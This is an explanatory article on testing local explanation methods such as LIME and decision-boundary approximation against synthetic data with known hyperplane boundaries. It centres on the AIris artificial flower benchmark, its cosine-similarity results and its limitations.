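# Testing explanation methods on synthetic data with known hyperplane boundaries

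## Classifiers, hyperplanes and local explanations

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that develops methods to explain a model's output in terms a person can follow. When the model sorts inputs into classes, the explanation is usually a list of weights, one for each input feature, some counting towards the decision and some against it. Different methods can produce contradictory lists for the same prediction, as Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. A tester needs the correct list to judge which method is right, but nobody has that list for a model trained on real data.

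One remedy is to use synthetic data. The tester picks a rule that separates two classes by flat boundaries with known coefficients, trains a model on examples labelled by that rule, and measures how closely each explanation method's weights match the coefficients. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, ran a test of this kind on computer-drawn pictures of flowers.

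### The boundary and its normal vector

A binary classifier is a function that takes a vector x and returns one of two classes, +1 or −1. The entries of x are numbers called features, such as a mortgage applicant's income and existing debt. Many classifiers compute the probability that the class is +1 and return +1 if it exceeds one half. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's output changes from one class to the other.

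The simplest boundary is flat. A hyperplane is the set of points where a weighted sum of the features equals a constant:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d = t

With two features the hyperplane is a line, and with three it is a plane. With more than three it can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. Points where the weighted sum is greater than t lie on one side, and points where it is less than t lie on the other. The vector of coefficients, w, is perpendicular to the hyperplane and is called its normal vector.

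For the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, w = (3, 4) and t = 10. At the point (1, 1), the weighted sum is 7, which is 3 less than t. Dividing this shortfall by the length of w, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the distance from the point to the line, 3/5 = 0.6. Scaled to length one, w becomes (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.6 in that direction leads from (1, 1) to (1.36, 1.48), which is on the line because 3 × 1.36 + 4 × 1.48 = 10. Reaching the line by changing x₁ alone would take a step of 1, and by changing x₂ alone, a step of 0.75.

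No other route is shorter. A step of length s at an angle θ to w raises the weighted sum by 5s·cos θ, and the sum has to rise by 3. Cos θ is largest, at 1, when the step runs exactly along w. At 60 degrees to w, the cosine is one half, so the route is twice as long. The normal vector therefore gives the proportions in which to change the features to flip the class with the least total change. Vlassopoulos and colleagues interpret the coefficients in their explanations this way, as the "direction of minimal change to switch the class".

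The shortest route to the line depends on the units, though. If x₂ is recorded in units a tenth the size, the same point becomes (1, 10), the line becomes 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 10, and the normal vector becomes (3, 0.4). The shortest route now runs almost entirely along x₁, although the classifier has not changed. Testers therefore put the features on a common scale first, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation. Vlassopoulos and colleagues require standardized and decorrelated features for the version of their method that works on tables of numbers.

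A boundary can also consist of several flat pieces, in which case the right weights for a single classifier can differ between inputs. Suppose class +1 requires both 3x₁ + 4x₂ < 10 and x₁ > 0.5. The point (1, 1) is in this class. It lies 0.6 from the sloping line and 0.5 from the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, whose normal vector is (1, 0), so the shortest path out of the class lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The point (2, 0.5) is also in class +1, but it is much closer to the sloping line, so both features matter there.

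### Weights for a single prediction

A local explanation is a vector of feature weights meant to account for one prediction of a model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check this list against what she knows about the disease. Another patient with the same prediction may get a different list. A global explanation gives one set of weights for the whole model, and a feature with a large global weight may have no weight near a particular input.

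Many methods obtain the vector from a surrogate model, which is a simple, usually linear, model fitted to the complex model's outputs in a limited region. The procedure generates artificial inputs in the region, runs the complex model on them, and fits a linear function g(x) = b·x + c to the results, without needing access to the complex model's internals. The coefficients b are the explanation. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, spreads the artificial inputs around the input to be explained and gives nearer ones more weight in the fit, while Vlassopoulos and colleagues place theirs around the nearest point they find on the decision boundary. Wherever the inputs lie, a linear surrogate that separates two classes has a hyperplane as its boundary, and b is the normal vector of that hyperplane. The explanation can therefore be tested against the true coefficients, since both are vectors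 with one number per feature.

### Comparing two vectors

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between an explanation's weights and the true normal vector is the cosine of the angle between them. It is +1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if the explanation gives the weights (4, 3) and the true normal vector is (3, 4), the dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both vectors have length 5. The similarity is therefore 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

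Multiplying the explanation by ten gives (40, 30), which has a length of 50 and a dot product of 240 with (3, 4), so the similarity is still 0.96. The measure should ignore scale in this way, because 30x₁ + 40x₂ = 100 describes the same line as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, and only the proportions among the coefficients determine the line's direction.

Reversing a normal vector reverses its score but leaves the boundary unchanged, since −3x₁ − 4x₂ = −10 is the same line as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. The reversed explanation (−4, −3), for example, scores −0.96. The tester therefore has to use the same positive class for the rule and the explanations, or a perfect explanation might score −1. The comparison also leaves out the constant t. A surrogate whose boundary is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 20 gets a perfect 1, although that line is 2.6 from the point (1, 1) and the true boundary is 0.6 from it.

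An explanation can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true weights and still be poor. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) gives an example with true weights (0.32, 0.20, 0.42). The explanation (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) ranks the three features correctly and scores 0.99, but (0.21, 0.30, 0.12) ranks them in exactly the reverse order and still scores 0.81. (Akhavan Rahnama writes that cosine similarity favours the reversed explanation, but the computed figures contradict this.) When the true weights and the explanation have only positive entries, the two vectors cannot point very far apart, so most of the differences between good and bad explanations appear near the top of the scale.

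### Why explanations lack an answer key

An ordinary classifier's errors are easy to count because its test set comes with labels, but no data set shows why a particular trained model assigned its labels. Akhavan Rahnama describes this as a contradiction: if someone could extract the correct weights from a black box, meaning a model whose workings nobody can read directly, it would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, calls the truth "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world data because it depends on what the trained network relies on. For example, outlining the bird in a photograph does not establish what the network relies on, since it may also be using the background.

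The usual substitute is fidelity, the degree to which a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that fidelity can be calculated in the same way as accuracy, with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. It can therefore be calculated for any model and any data.

But different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the two features are equal at every point used to test the surrogate. Surrogates with weights (7, 0) and (0, 7) both reproduce every output exactly, so they have perfect fidelity, but their cosine similarities with the true weights (3, 4) are 0.6 and 0.8. Real features are seldom identical, but they are often strongly correlated, and then a surrogate can have the wrong weights and still have almost perfect fidelity.

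*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example where this would do harm. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Both are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race can copy the predictions fairly well, and its explanation would be that the model predicted an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole. ProPublica's linear model of the score depended on race. COMPAS is proprietary, so Rudin can claim only that the score may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

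High fidelity to a model does not guarantee that a surrogate describes the data well, even when the model is a good one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variance in the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%. Eshbaugh's surrogate covered the whole data set rather than the surroundings of one input, so these figures do not apply directly to local explanations.

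There is also a more practical reason why fidelity is a poor way to rank the methods. Each method draws its own sample in its own region, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to judge one method's surrogate on a sample that another method generated. They measured fidelity as the share of correct classifications for their own method and as the share of explained variance for their variant of LIME, and these two percentages are not comparable.

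### The design of the test

Known hyperplanes supply the missing answer key. The test has five steps:

1. Choose one or more hyperplanes and a way of combining them into two classes. This is the data rule.
2. Generate inputs at random and label each one by the rule.
3. Train a classifier on the labelled inputs without giving it the rule, and check on fresh inputs that it classifies nearly all of them correctly.
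4. Run each explanation method on a number of single predictions, which yields one vector per prediction.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each vector and the normal vector of a true hyperplane, and average the results.

Other tests on synthetic data provide less detailed ground truth. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, adds a telltale pattern to a background signal and records its position. The paper on image classifiers mentioned above pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes. In both, the ground truth is a location. A hyperplane also determines the relative weight of each feature and the direction of its effect, so a test can check an explanation for more kinds of error.

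The test depends heavily on step 3, because the explanation describes the trained model, whereas the answer key describes the rule. According to an online survey of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the central assumption of such tests is that a model that predicts accurately relies on the intended features. This is more plausible when the data contain no other clue to the class. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, objects that nothing guarantees a match between a truth derived from synthetic data and the imperfect model that training produces. If the two differ, an explanation could describe the model correctly and still score badly.

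Researchers disagree about whether to judge explanations against the process that generated the data or the behaviour of the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the two in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and take the model as their standard, even where it relies on a spurious correlation. Anyone who scores explanations against the coefficients of the data rule must either reject that standard or argue that the model has learned the rule.

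They also disagree about what an explanation should recover. Vlassopoulos and colleagues hold that explanations of a classifier should depend only on the decision boundary, and they look for the part of it nearest to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation to approximate the model's output near the input, wherever the boundary lies. Both aims can lead to the same vector when there is a single flat boundary, but they can lead to different vectors when there are two hyperplanes. A low similarity to one of the hyperplanes may then mean that the method failed or that it was designed to find something else.

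## The artificial flower benchmark and its results

Vlassopoulos and colleagues built their test with two hyperplanes, so a method can recover one accurately and still miss the one nearest to the image. Vlassopoulos (2019) introduced the group's explanation method in *Decision Boundary Approximation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, and tried it on simulated two-dimensional points, handwritten digits and text messages. The 2020 paper extended the method to images, and the researchers made the flower pictures to check the extension.

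### The flowers and their two classes

The researchers wrote a program that draws flowers and named the data set AIris, for Artificial Iris, after the iris measurements that R. A. Fisher made famous. Each picture is 128 by 128 pixels and depends on five numbers: petal length (PL), petal width (PW), sepal length (SL), sepal width (SW) and colour (C), a mix of red and magenta. Sepals are the leaf-like parts around the petals. The program picks each number independently, with every value in its range equally likely. They generated 4,000 flowers for training and 2,000 for testing.

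A flower belongs to class A if it meets both of these conditions, and to class B otherwise:

0.33PL + 0.33PW + 0.33C < 0.5

0.33PL + 0.33PW + 0.33SL > 0.4

Each condition has a hyperplane as its boundary. The "colour hyperplane" is the boundary that involves C, and the "sepal hyperplane" is the one that involves SL.

A flower with the average value of every parameter (PL = 0.5, PW = 0.4, SL = 0.5, SW = 0.4 and C = 0.45) is in class A, because its colour sum, 0.33 × 1.35 = 0.446, is below 0.5 and its sepal sum, 0.33 × 1.4 = 0.462, is above 0.4. Raising C to 0.7 increases the colour sum to 0.528 and puts the flower in class B. Shrinking the petals instead, to PL = 0.35 and PW = 0.25, also puts it in class B, because the sepal sum falls to 0.363.

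Larger petals therefore help a flower meet the sepal condition but bring it closer to the limit of the colour condition. Sepal width appears in neither condition, so a correct explanation gives it no weight.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues chose the hyperplanes to make the classes roughly equal in size, and 47.43% of the training flowers are in class A. Colour seems to separate the pictures in the two classes, but the researchers remark that the rest of the rule is hard to spot by eye.

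### Converting the true coefficients

Every feature in the rule has a coefficient of 0.33, but the features vary by different amounts. Petal width ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 and petal length only from 0.3 to 0.7. The explanation methods work with standardised features, so the researchers had to convert the true coefficients to the same scale before comparing them.

The standard deviation of a uniform distribution from a to b is (b − a)/√12. For petal length this is 0.4/3.464 = 0.115. If PL′ is the number of standard deviations by which a flower's petal length exceeds the mean, then PL = 0.5 + 0.115PL′, and

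0.33PL = 0.165 + 0.038PL′

The constant 0.165 moves to the other side of the inequality, and the new coefficient is 0.33 × 0.115 = 0.038. The same step for the other features turns the rule into

0.038PL′ + 0.057PW′ + 0.067C′ < 0.0545

0.038PL′ + 0.057PW′ + 0.038SL′ > −0.062

| Parameter | Range | Standard deviation | Colour hyperplane | Sepal hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal length (PL) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
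| Petal width (PW) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.173 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sepal length (SL) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Sepal width (SW) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.173 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour (C) | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.202 | 0.067 | 0 |

The conversion affects the scores less than one might expect. An explanation that picks the right three features and weights them equally still has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with either hyperplane's converted coefficients.

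The signs have a much larger effect. If class A is the positive class, both normal vectors have to point into class A. In the order of the table, the sepal hyperplane's vector is (0.038, 0.057, 0.038, 0, 0) and the colour hyperplane's vector is (−0.038, −0.057, 0, 0, −0.067). The colour hyperplane's components are negative because smaller values bring a flower into class A across that boundary. The vectors' cosine similarity is −0.63, an angle of about 129 degrees.

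### From pixels to petals

The classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes an image through layers of small learned filters. It learned from only the pixels and class labels. It correctly classified 99.33% of the training images and 98.75% of the 2,000 test images, making 25 errors on the test set. Vlassopoulos and colleagues infer that its decision boundary must be very similar to the two hyperplanes, at least on images from the same program. This inference is reasonable, although accuracy doesn't measure the boundary's direction.

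A list of pixel weights would be little use as an explanation, since no pixel stands for petal length. Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is also misleading, because shifting a flower slightly changes many pixels even though the flower looks the same to a viewer. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The autoencoder reduces a flower picture's 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 pixel values to 10 numbers, which are the picture's coordinates in a latent space. Training pushes the coordinates of the whole data set towards a standard normal distribution, which makes straight-line distance a sensible measure in that space.

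To find the class of a point in the latent space, the researchers rebuild the image and run the CNN on it. This works only if rebuilding an image leaves its class unchanged, a property they call label stability. With ordinary training, 74% of the test images kept their class. The researchers tried adding a penalty for changed probabilities to the training objective, but this made the latent space less linear. They then returned to ordinary training for 200 passes through the data and kept the version of the autoencoder that changed the CNN's probabilities least, which raised label stability to 90%.

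The ten latent coordinates have no names, so the researchers had to connect them with petals and sepals. For each of the five parameters, they labelled the value in every training image as large or small, depending on whether it was above the middle of its range. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to predict the label from the coordinates. They call these five models annotators. The annotator for petal length outputs the probability that the petals are long, and its coefficients give a direction in the latent space along which petals lengthen. To check the directions, the researchers moved a flower one step along each, rebuilt the picture and looked at what had changed.

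Annotations like these can mislead when features are correlated. Vlassopoulos and colleagues give the example of photographs in which all the men have short hair and all the women have long hair, so an attribute meant for gender also reflects hair length. This is less of a danger with AIris because the program picks the five parameters independently.

### The four methods

DBA-ATT (decision boundary approximation with attributes) is the image version of the boundary method. It searches and samples in the latent space, with 500 artificial points for each image. Its linear surrogate uses the annotators' five probabilities as features.

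The researchers built LIME-ATT, a hybrid, for this comparison because standard LIME cannot learn attributes from annotations. They kept DBA-ATT's autoencoder and annotators, replaced its search and sampling with LIME's, and fitted the surrogate to the CNN's probabilities instead of its classes. They also left out the step in which LIME preselects a few features. LIME-ATT's scores are therefore evidence about LIME's strategy, not about how the standard LIME software would perform on flower pictures.

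CEM-MAF, the Contrastive Explanation Method with Monotonic Attribute Functions, generates an image that resembles the original but belongs to the other class, instead of fitting a surrogate. The differences between the two images' attributes serve as the weights. The researchers used the variant that looks for the smallest addition that would change the class, and its objective penalises the removal of attributes. This suits AIris badly, because a flower in class B with large petals and a high value of C can enter class A only if at least one of these decreases, so the objective penalises the correct answer. Vlassopoulos and colleagues don't discuss this, but it may have lowered CEM-MAF's scores.

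The GLOBAL baseline is a single logistic regression that predicts the CNN's classes over the whole training set, and it returns the same vector for every image. Its features are the true flower parameters, an advantage the other three methods don't have.

### Results on the pictures

The researchers drew 50 test images at random from those with label stability and ran every method on them. For each explanation they computed two cosine similarities. Closest-hyperplane similarity compares the explanation with the true hyperplane nearest to the image. Best-match similarity is the larger of the explanation's similarities with the two hyperplanes. (The 2020 paper labels them "Cosine Similarity-" and "Cosine Similarity+".)

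The average flower from the example above lies 0.57 from the colour hyperplane and 0.79 from the sepal hyperplane, in standardised units. If a method returned the sepal hyperplane's normal vector for this flower, its best-match similarity would be 1 and its closest-hyperplane similarity would be −0.63.

A third measure, latent distance, is how far one must move from the image's position in the latent space, in the direction the explanation gives, before the CNN's answer changes. The table shows averages over the 50 images, except for GLOBAL's fidelity, which covers the training set.

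| Method | Closest-hyperplane similarity | Best-match similarity | Latent distance | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA-ATT | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.6 | 97.0% of classes in its own sample |
| LIME-ATT | 0.570 | 0.719 | 1.0 | 21.7% of variance in the CNN's probabilities |
| CEM-MAF | 0.458 | 0.640 | 1.0 | no surrogate |
| GLOBAL | 0.403 | 0.454 | 1.8 | 73.6% of classes in the training set |

DBA-ATT has the highest similarities and the shortest distance. The fidelity figures are not comparable across methods. Every method scores lower on the closest hyperplane than on the best match. Vlassopoulos and colleagues attribute this to class B flowers for which crossing the closest hyperplane does not change the class.

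The latent distances are weaker evidence for DBA-ATT than the cosine similarities are. DBA-ATT tries many sampling widths and keeps the one whose direction reaches the boundary soonest, so it selects for a short distance. It does not use the true coefficients, so it has no such built-in advantage on the cosine similarities.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues conclude from the average best-match score of 0.925 that DBA-ATT recovers one of the hyperplanes "extremely well". That seems generous, since a similarity of 0.925 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. An explanation with the colour hyperplane's exact weights, except for a weight of zero on petal length, would score 0.92. The average is therefore compatible with errors as serious as missing the least important of the three relevant features.

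Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. The researchers scaled the true coefficients by each parameter's standard deviation over all flowers. DBA-ATT scales its attributes by their standard deviation in its own sample of 500 points, and those attributes are probabilities of being large rather than lengths or widths. Even a surrogate that matched the boundary perfectly could therefore have weights in somewhat different proportions from the scaled true coefficients.

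### Two individual flowers

The 2020 paper also shows the images on which DBA-ATT had its largest and smallest advantages. In the worst case, DBA-ATT, LIME-ATT and CEM-MAF all reach the boundary after about the same distance, and DBA-ATT's weights are only slightly closer to those of the nearest hyperplane than the other methods' weights. This case is the worst by latent distance, so another of the 50 flowers may have had a lower cosine similarity. No other method reached the boundary sooner than DBA-ATT on any of the 50 flowers.

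In the best case, DBA-ATT's weights resemble those of the closest hyperplane, while the other methods' weights resemble those of neither hyperplane. Vlassopoulos and colleagues think the other methods averaged the two. None of those methods identified petal length as relevant, although it is part of both conditions.

The true coefficients show how this can happen. When the two normal vectors are scaled to length one and added, the petal weights nearly cancel. Petal length has a weight of −0.40 in one vector and +0.49 in the other, which sum to 0.09, and the petal width weights sum to 0.13. Sepal length keeps its weight of 0.49 and colour its weight of −0.70. A reader given this sum as an explanation would conclude that petals hardly matter. Its cosine similarity with each normal vector is 0.43.

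GLOBAL's scores are close to that figure. Because GLOBAL gives every image the same vector, its best-match similarity is 0.454 for all 50 images, and its average similarity to the closest hyperplane is 0.403. This is roughly what one would expect when one set of weights has to describe two opposed boundaries. LIME-ATT and CEM-MAF do better than an even average but much worse than DBA-ATT.

### The same test without pictures

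A low score in the image experiment could arise because the CNN had not learned the rule exactly, the autoencoder distorted the flowers, or the annotators mixed up the attributes. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tabular data, without a CNN, autoencoder or annotators. The inputs were the five standardised parameters of the same flowers, and the methods had to explain the true class rule itself.

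DBA-TAB, the boundary method's version for tabular data, replaced DBA-ATT, and LIME replaced LIME-ATT. The researchers used the same 50 test cases and did not run CEM-MAF or GLOBAL.

| Method | Closest-hyperplane similarity | Best-match similarity | Distance to the boundary | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA-TAB | 0.906 | 0.998 | 0.7 | 95% of classes in its own sample |
| LIME | 0.665 | 0.773 | 0.9 | 33.9% of variance in the class probabilities |

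The best-match score of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees, so the boundary method recovers one of the two hyperplanes almost perfectly when it has the right features and an exact classifier. The image version adds the CNN, the autoencoder, the annotators and the change of scale that comes with them, so the drop to 0.925 on the pictures must come from these additions. Because the researchers removed all of them at once, their figures can't show which one lowers the score the most.

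LIME also improves without the pictures, but the boundary method still scores higher. Its lead on closest-hyperplane similarity is 0.29 with pictures and 0.24 without, and its lead on best-match similarity is 0.21 with pictures and 0.23 without. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the explanation methods account for most of the result, at least for these two methods.

The tabular test also gave LIME a slightly different task from the image test. LIME had to fit a step instead of a slope, because the true rule used in the tabular test outputs only 0 or 1, while the CNN in the image test outputs probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. LIME accepts such input, and its scores went up anyway.

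### How firm the averages are

Vlassopoulos and colleagues report means over 50 cases, with no error bars, standard deviations or significance tests, but the geometry gives some sense of the uncertainty. If a method returns the exact normal vector of the wrong hyperplane for one image, its closest-hyperplane similarity on that image is −0.63 instead of 1, and its average over 50 images falls by 0.033. LIME-ATT's lead of 0.112 over CEM-MAF equals the effect of between three and four such errors, so a different draw of 50 images might reverse their order. DBA-ATT's lead of 0.288 over LIME-ATT equals the effect of almost nine, so that ranking looks much safer, especially as the tabular test gives the same order.

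All 50 explanations describe the same trained CNN and depend on the same autoencoder, and the researchers report only one run. Retraining both from a different random start might shift all the averages together, and testing more images would not remove this uncertainty.

The selection of images may also matter. The 50 images exclude the roughly 10% of test flowers that changed class when the autoencoder rebuilt them. Flowers close to the boundary are the most likely to change class under a small distortion, so the sample probably includes too few of them.

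The researchers designed both the benchmark and the method that won on it. They write that they like AIris because a standard autoencoder can learn it easily, yet it is hard enough to reveal differences between methods. They name DBA-ATT's dependence on a good autoencoder as one of its main limitations. But LIME-ATT uses the same autoencoder, so having data that is easy for an autoencoder to learn does not explain DBA-ATT's lead over it. The settings are a more likely source of unfairness, because DBA-ATT adjusts its sampling width for each image, while LIME-ATT used the LIME software's default width throughout.

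### Publication and later use

The paper by Vlassopoulos and colleagues does not seem to have gone beyond a preprint. Eindhoven University of Technology lists it as an online article from June 2020, ahead of print, and Tilburg University lists the same text as a working paper. Neither record mentions a journal or conference version.

AIris has apparently had little use since. The paper gives no address for the images or the program that draws them, so repeating the image experiment requires writing a new program. The tabular version is easy to recreate from the ranges and the class rule alone. DFKI's catalogue of studies that compare explanations with ground truth from data sets does not list Vlassopoulos among the works of 2020.

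Other researchers have built and released their own image benchmarks. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) introduced AIXI-Shape and AIXI-Color, two synthetic datasets with images the same size as those in AIris but with 50,000 training images. The data and the scripts that generate them are public. *FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-drawn birds and also has public data and code. It estimates how important each part is, such as the beak, by removing it from the picture and measuring the effect, so the ground truth comes from the trained model's behaviour. *XAI-Units* supplies both the data and models with controlled mechanisms, so there is no need to assume that training has recovered a rule.

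## The case for explaining the nearest decision boundary

Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary. Their example is a bank that turns down a mortgage application and gives the applicant only the decision, not a probability. She may not care that a better credit score would have lowered her estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but she probably cares what would have changed the bank's decision, and that depends on where the boundary lies.

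Vlassopoulos and colleagues also base their case on how classifiers are trained. Developers mostly optimise a classifier for accuracy, which depends only on which side of the boundary each input falls on. Its probabilities are often uncalibrated, so among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, the share of positives may be far from 80%. Some classifiers don't output probabilities. A support vector machine outputs a signed score, which Vlassopoulos and colleagues had to convert into a probability before running LIME.

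Poor calibration is a stronger argument for explaining the boundary when a model's probabilities are distorted differently in different places. Two such models can assign the same class to every input while their probabilities rise in different directions at a given point. Explanations based on probabilities would then differ between the two models, but explanations based on the boundary would not. The argument is weaker if the probabilities are too extreme everywhere but still rise and fall with the correct ones. The direction of steepest increase at each point is then the same as for the correct probabilities, and cosine similarity ignores length.

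### Sampling around the input

A third argument is that sampling around the input mixes up different parts of the boundary. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) made this argument against LIME in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. The LIME software draws artificial inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole data set, then gives more weight to those near the input. Laugel and colleagues claim that this favours features that matter across the whole data set and hides those that matter only locally.

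They illustrated the problem with a random forest trained on half-moons, a standard two-dimensional data set of two interlocking crescents. They plotted LIME's linear boundary for three inputs in different parts of the plane. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary runs in different directions near the three points. For one input, LIME's line sloped upwards where the nearest part of the forest's boundary slopes downwards.

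If an input is far from the decision boundary and only very near points are given weight, those points may all belong to one class. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *ABLE* that a surrogate can then reproduce every classification in the neighbourhood even though its own boundary runs in the wrong direction.

Laugel and colleagues instead centred the sample near the decision boundary. Their method, LocalSurrogate, first runs a search called Growing Spheres, which generates points in a sphere around the input and enlarges the sphere until it finds a point of the other class. LocalSurrogate then draws points uniformly from a second sphere centred on that point, labels them with the classifier and fits the surrogate to the labels.

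To compare methods, they scored every surrogate on fresh points drawn uniformly from a sphere around the input, so that the fidelity figures would not each come from a different region. The score is the AUC, which measures how well the surrogate's output separates the classifier's two classes there. It is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. LIME-K in the table is LIME with a narrower weighting, which they tuned for each data set. The last four data sets come from the public repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI).

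| Data set | LIME | LIME-K | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On half-moons, narrowing LIME's weighting works almost as well as moving the sample. On the other four sets, LocalSurrogate scores 0.09 to 0.15 higher than LIME-K, so tuning the width does not seem to be enough there. However, the score is biased toward the boundary view because it uses classes rather than probabilities. It also requires the sphere to contain both classes, and Laugel and colleagues listed radii too small to reach the boundary as an unsolved problem.

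*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) instead proposes keeping the sample around the input but fitting a surrogate made of several linear pieces, so that it doesn't have to average two directions where the boundary bends. But such a surrogate can have several normal vectors, so a tester would have to decide which one to compare with the true hyperplane.

### DBA-TAB step by step

DBA-TAB, the tabular version of the 2020 boundary method, also searches for a boundary point first and then samples around it, but its search and sampling methods differ from LocalSurrogate's.

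**Detection.** The method takes the k training points nearest to the input x₀ that belong to the other class. It then uses bisection to locate the boundary on the straight line from x₀ to each of them, repeatedly checking the class at the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different classes. Suppose x₀ is (1, 1), the boundary is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, and one of the training points is (2, 2). The midpoint (1.5, 1.5) has a weighted sum of 10.5, so it lies across the boundary. The next midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a sum of 8.75, so it lies on the same side as x₀. The search converges on (1.43, 1.43), which is 0.61 from x₀. A second training point at (3, 1) leads to the boundary point (2, 1), at a distance of 1. The method keeps the nearest boundary point found, x_b, which here is (1.43, 1.43). The closest point anywhere on the boundary is 0.6 from x₀, so searching only along these lines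 finds a point almost as close in this example.

**Simulation.** For each of the d features, the method makes two copies of x_b, one with the feature raised by α and one with it lowered by α, where α = r‖x_b − x₀‖. These 2d points are the corners of a diamond in two dimensions and of an octahedron in three. The method then draws m artificial points from the convex hull of the corners, which is the diamond together with its interior. For each artificial point it picks 2d random weights that are at least zero and sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the corners. The coordinate for feature j is therefore

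x_j = x_{b,j} + α(w_{j,+} − w_{j,−})

When the two weights for a feature are similar, they nearly cancel and the feature's value hardly changes. Most of the variation in each artificial point therefore comes from a few features. The classifier labels all m points.

**Explanation.** The method fits a logistic regression without a penalty term to the labelled points, and its coefficients are the explanation.

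The remaining choice is r, which sets the size of the diamond. DBA-TAB tries each value on a grid, follows the resulting explanation from x₀ until the class changes, and keeps the r that gives the shortest route. In the flower and UCI tests, the grid had 28 values between 0.1 and 10 and m was 500, so one explanation required the classifier to label about 14,000 artificial points, compared with 500 for LIME.

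Vlassopoulos and colleagues rejected LocalSurrogate's sphere because the number of points needed to fill a sphere densely grows exponentially with the number of features (the curse of dimensionality). Placing sample points so that every part of the sphere is within half a radius of one takes at least 2² = 4 points with two features and at least 2³², more than four billion, with 32.

A linear surrogate with 32 features has 33 coefficients, and it can estimate them from 500 points spread thinly through a 32-dimensional diamond or sphere, as long as the boundary is nearly flat in the sampled region. High dimension is a bigger problem for the search for a border point. Suppose the boundary is flat and Growing Spheres has reached twice the distance to it. One in three random points on that sphere lies across the boundary with two features, but fewer than one in 500 does with 32 features, so the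 search either calls the classifier many times or settles for a border point that is much too far away. DBA-TAB avoids this because its lines lead to points already known to be in the other class. Vlassopoulos and colleagues did not run LocalSurrogate in their experiments, so they did not measure how much the change helps.

The diamond also has a problem with dimension, because its points tend to lie closer to x_b as the number of features grows. The sampling formula implies that the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an artificial point from x_b is α/√(2d + 1), which is 0.45α with two features, 0.30α with five and only 0.04α with 279, the largest number in the UCI tests. A fixed r would therefore give a much narrower sample on data with many features, so the automatic choice of r matters more than it may seem.

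### Evidence that needs no known coefficients

Real data have no true hyperplane to compare an explanation with, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in the direction of the explanation, as they did for the flowers. For a single flat boundary, this distance equals the shortest distance divided by the cosine similarity between the explanation and the normal vector. If the similarity is zero or negative, moving in that direction never reaches the boundary.

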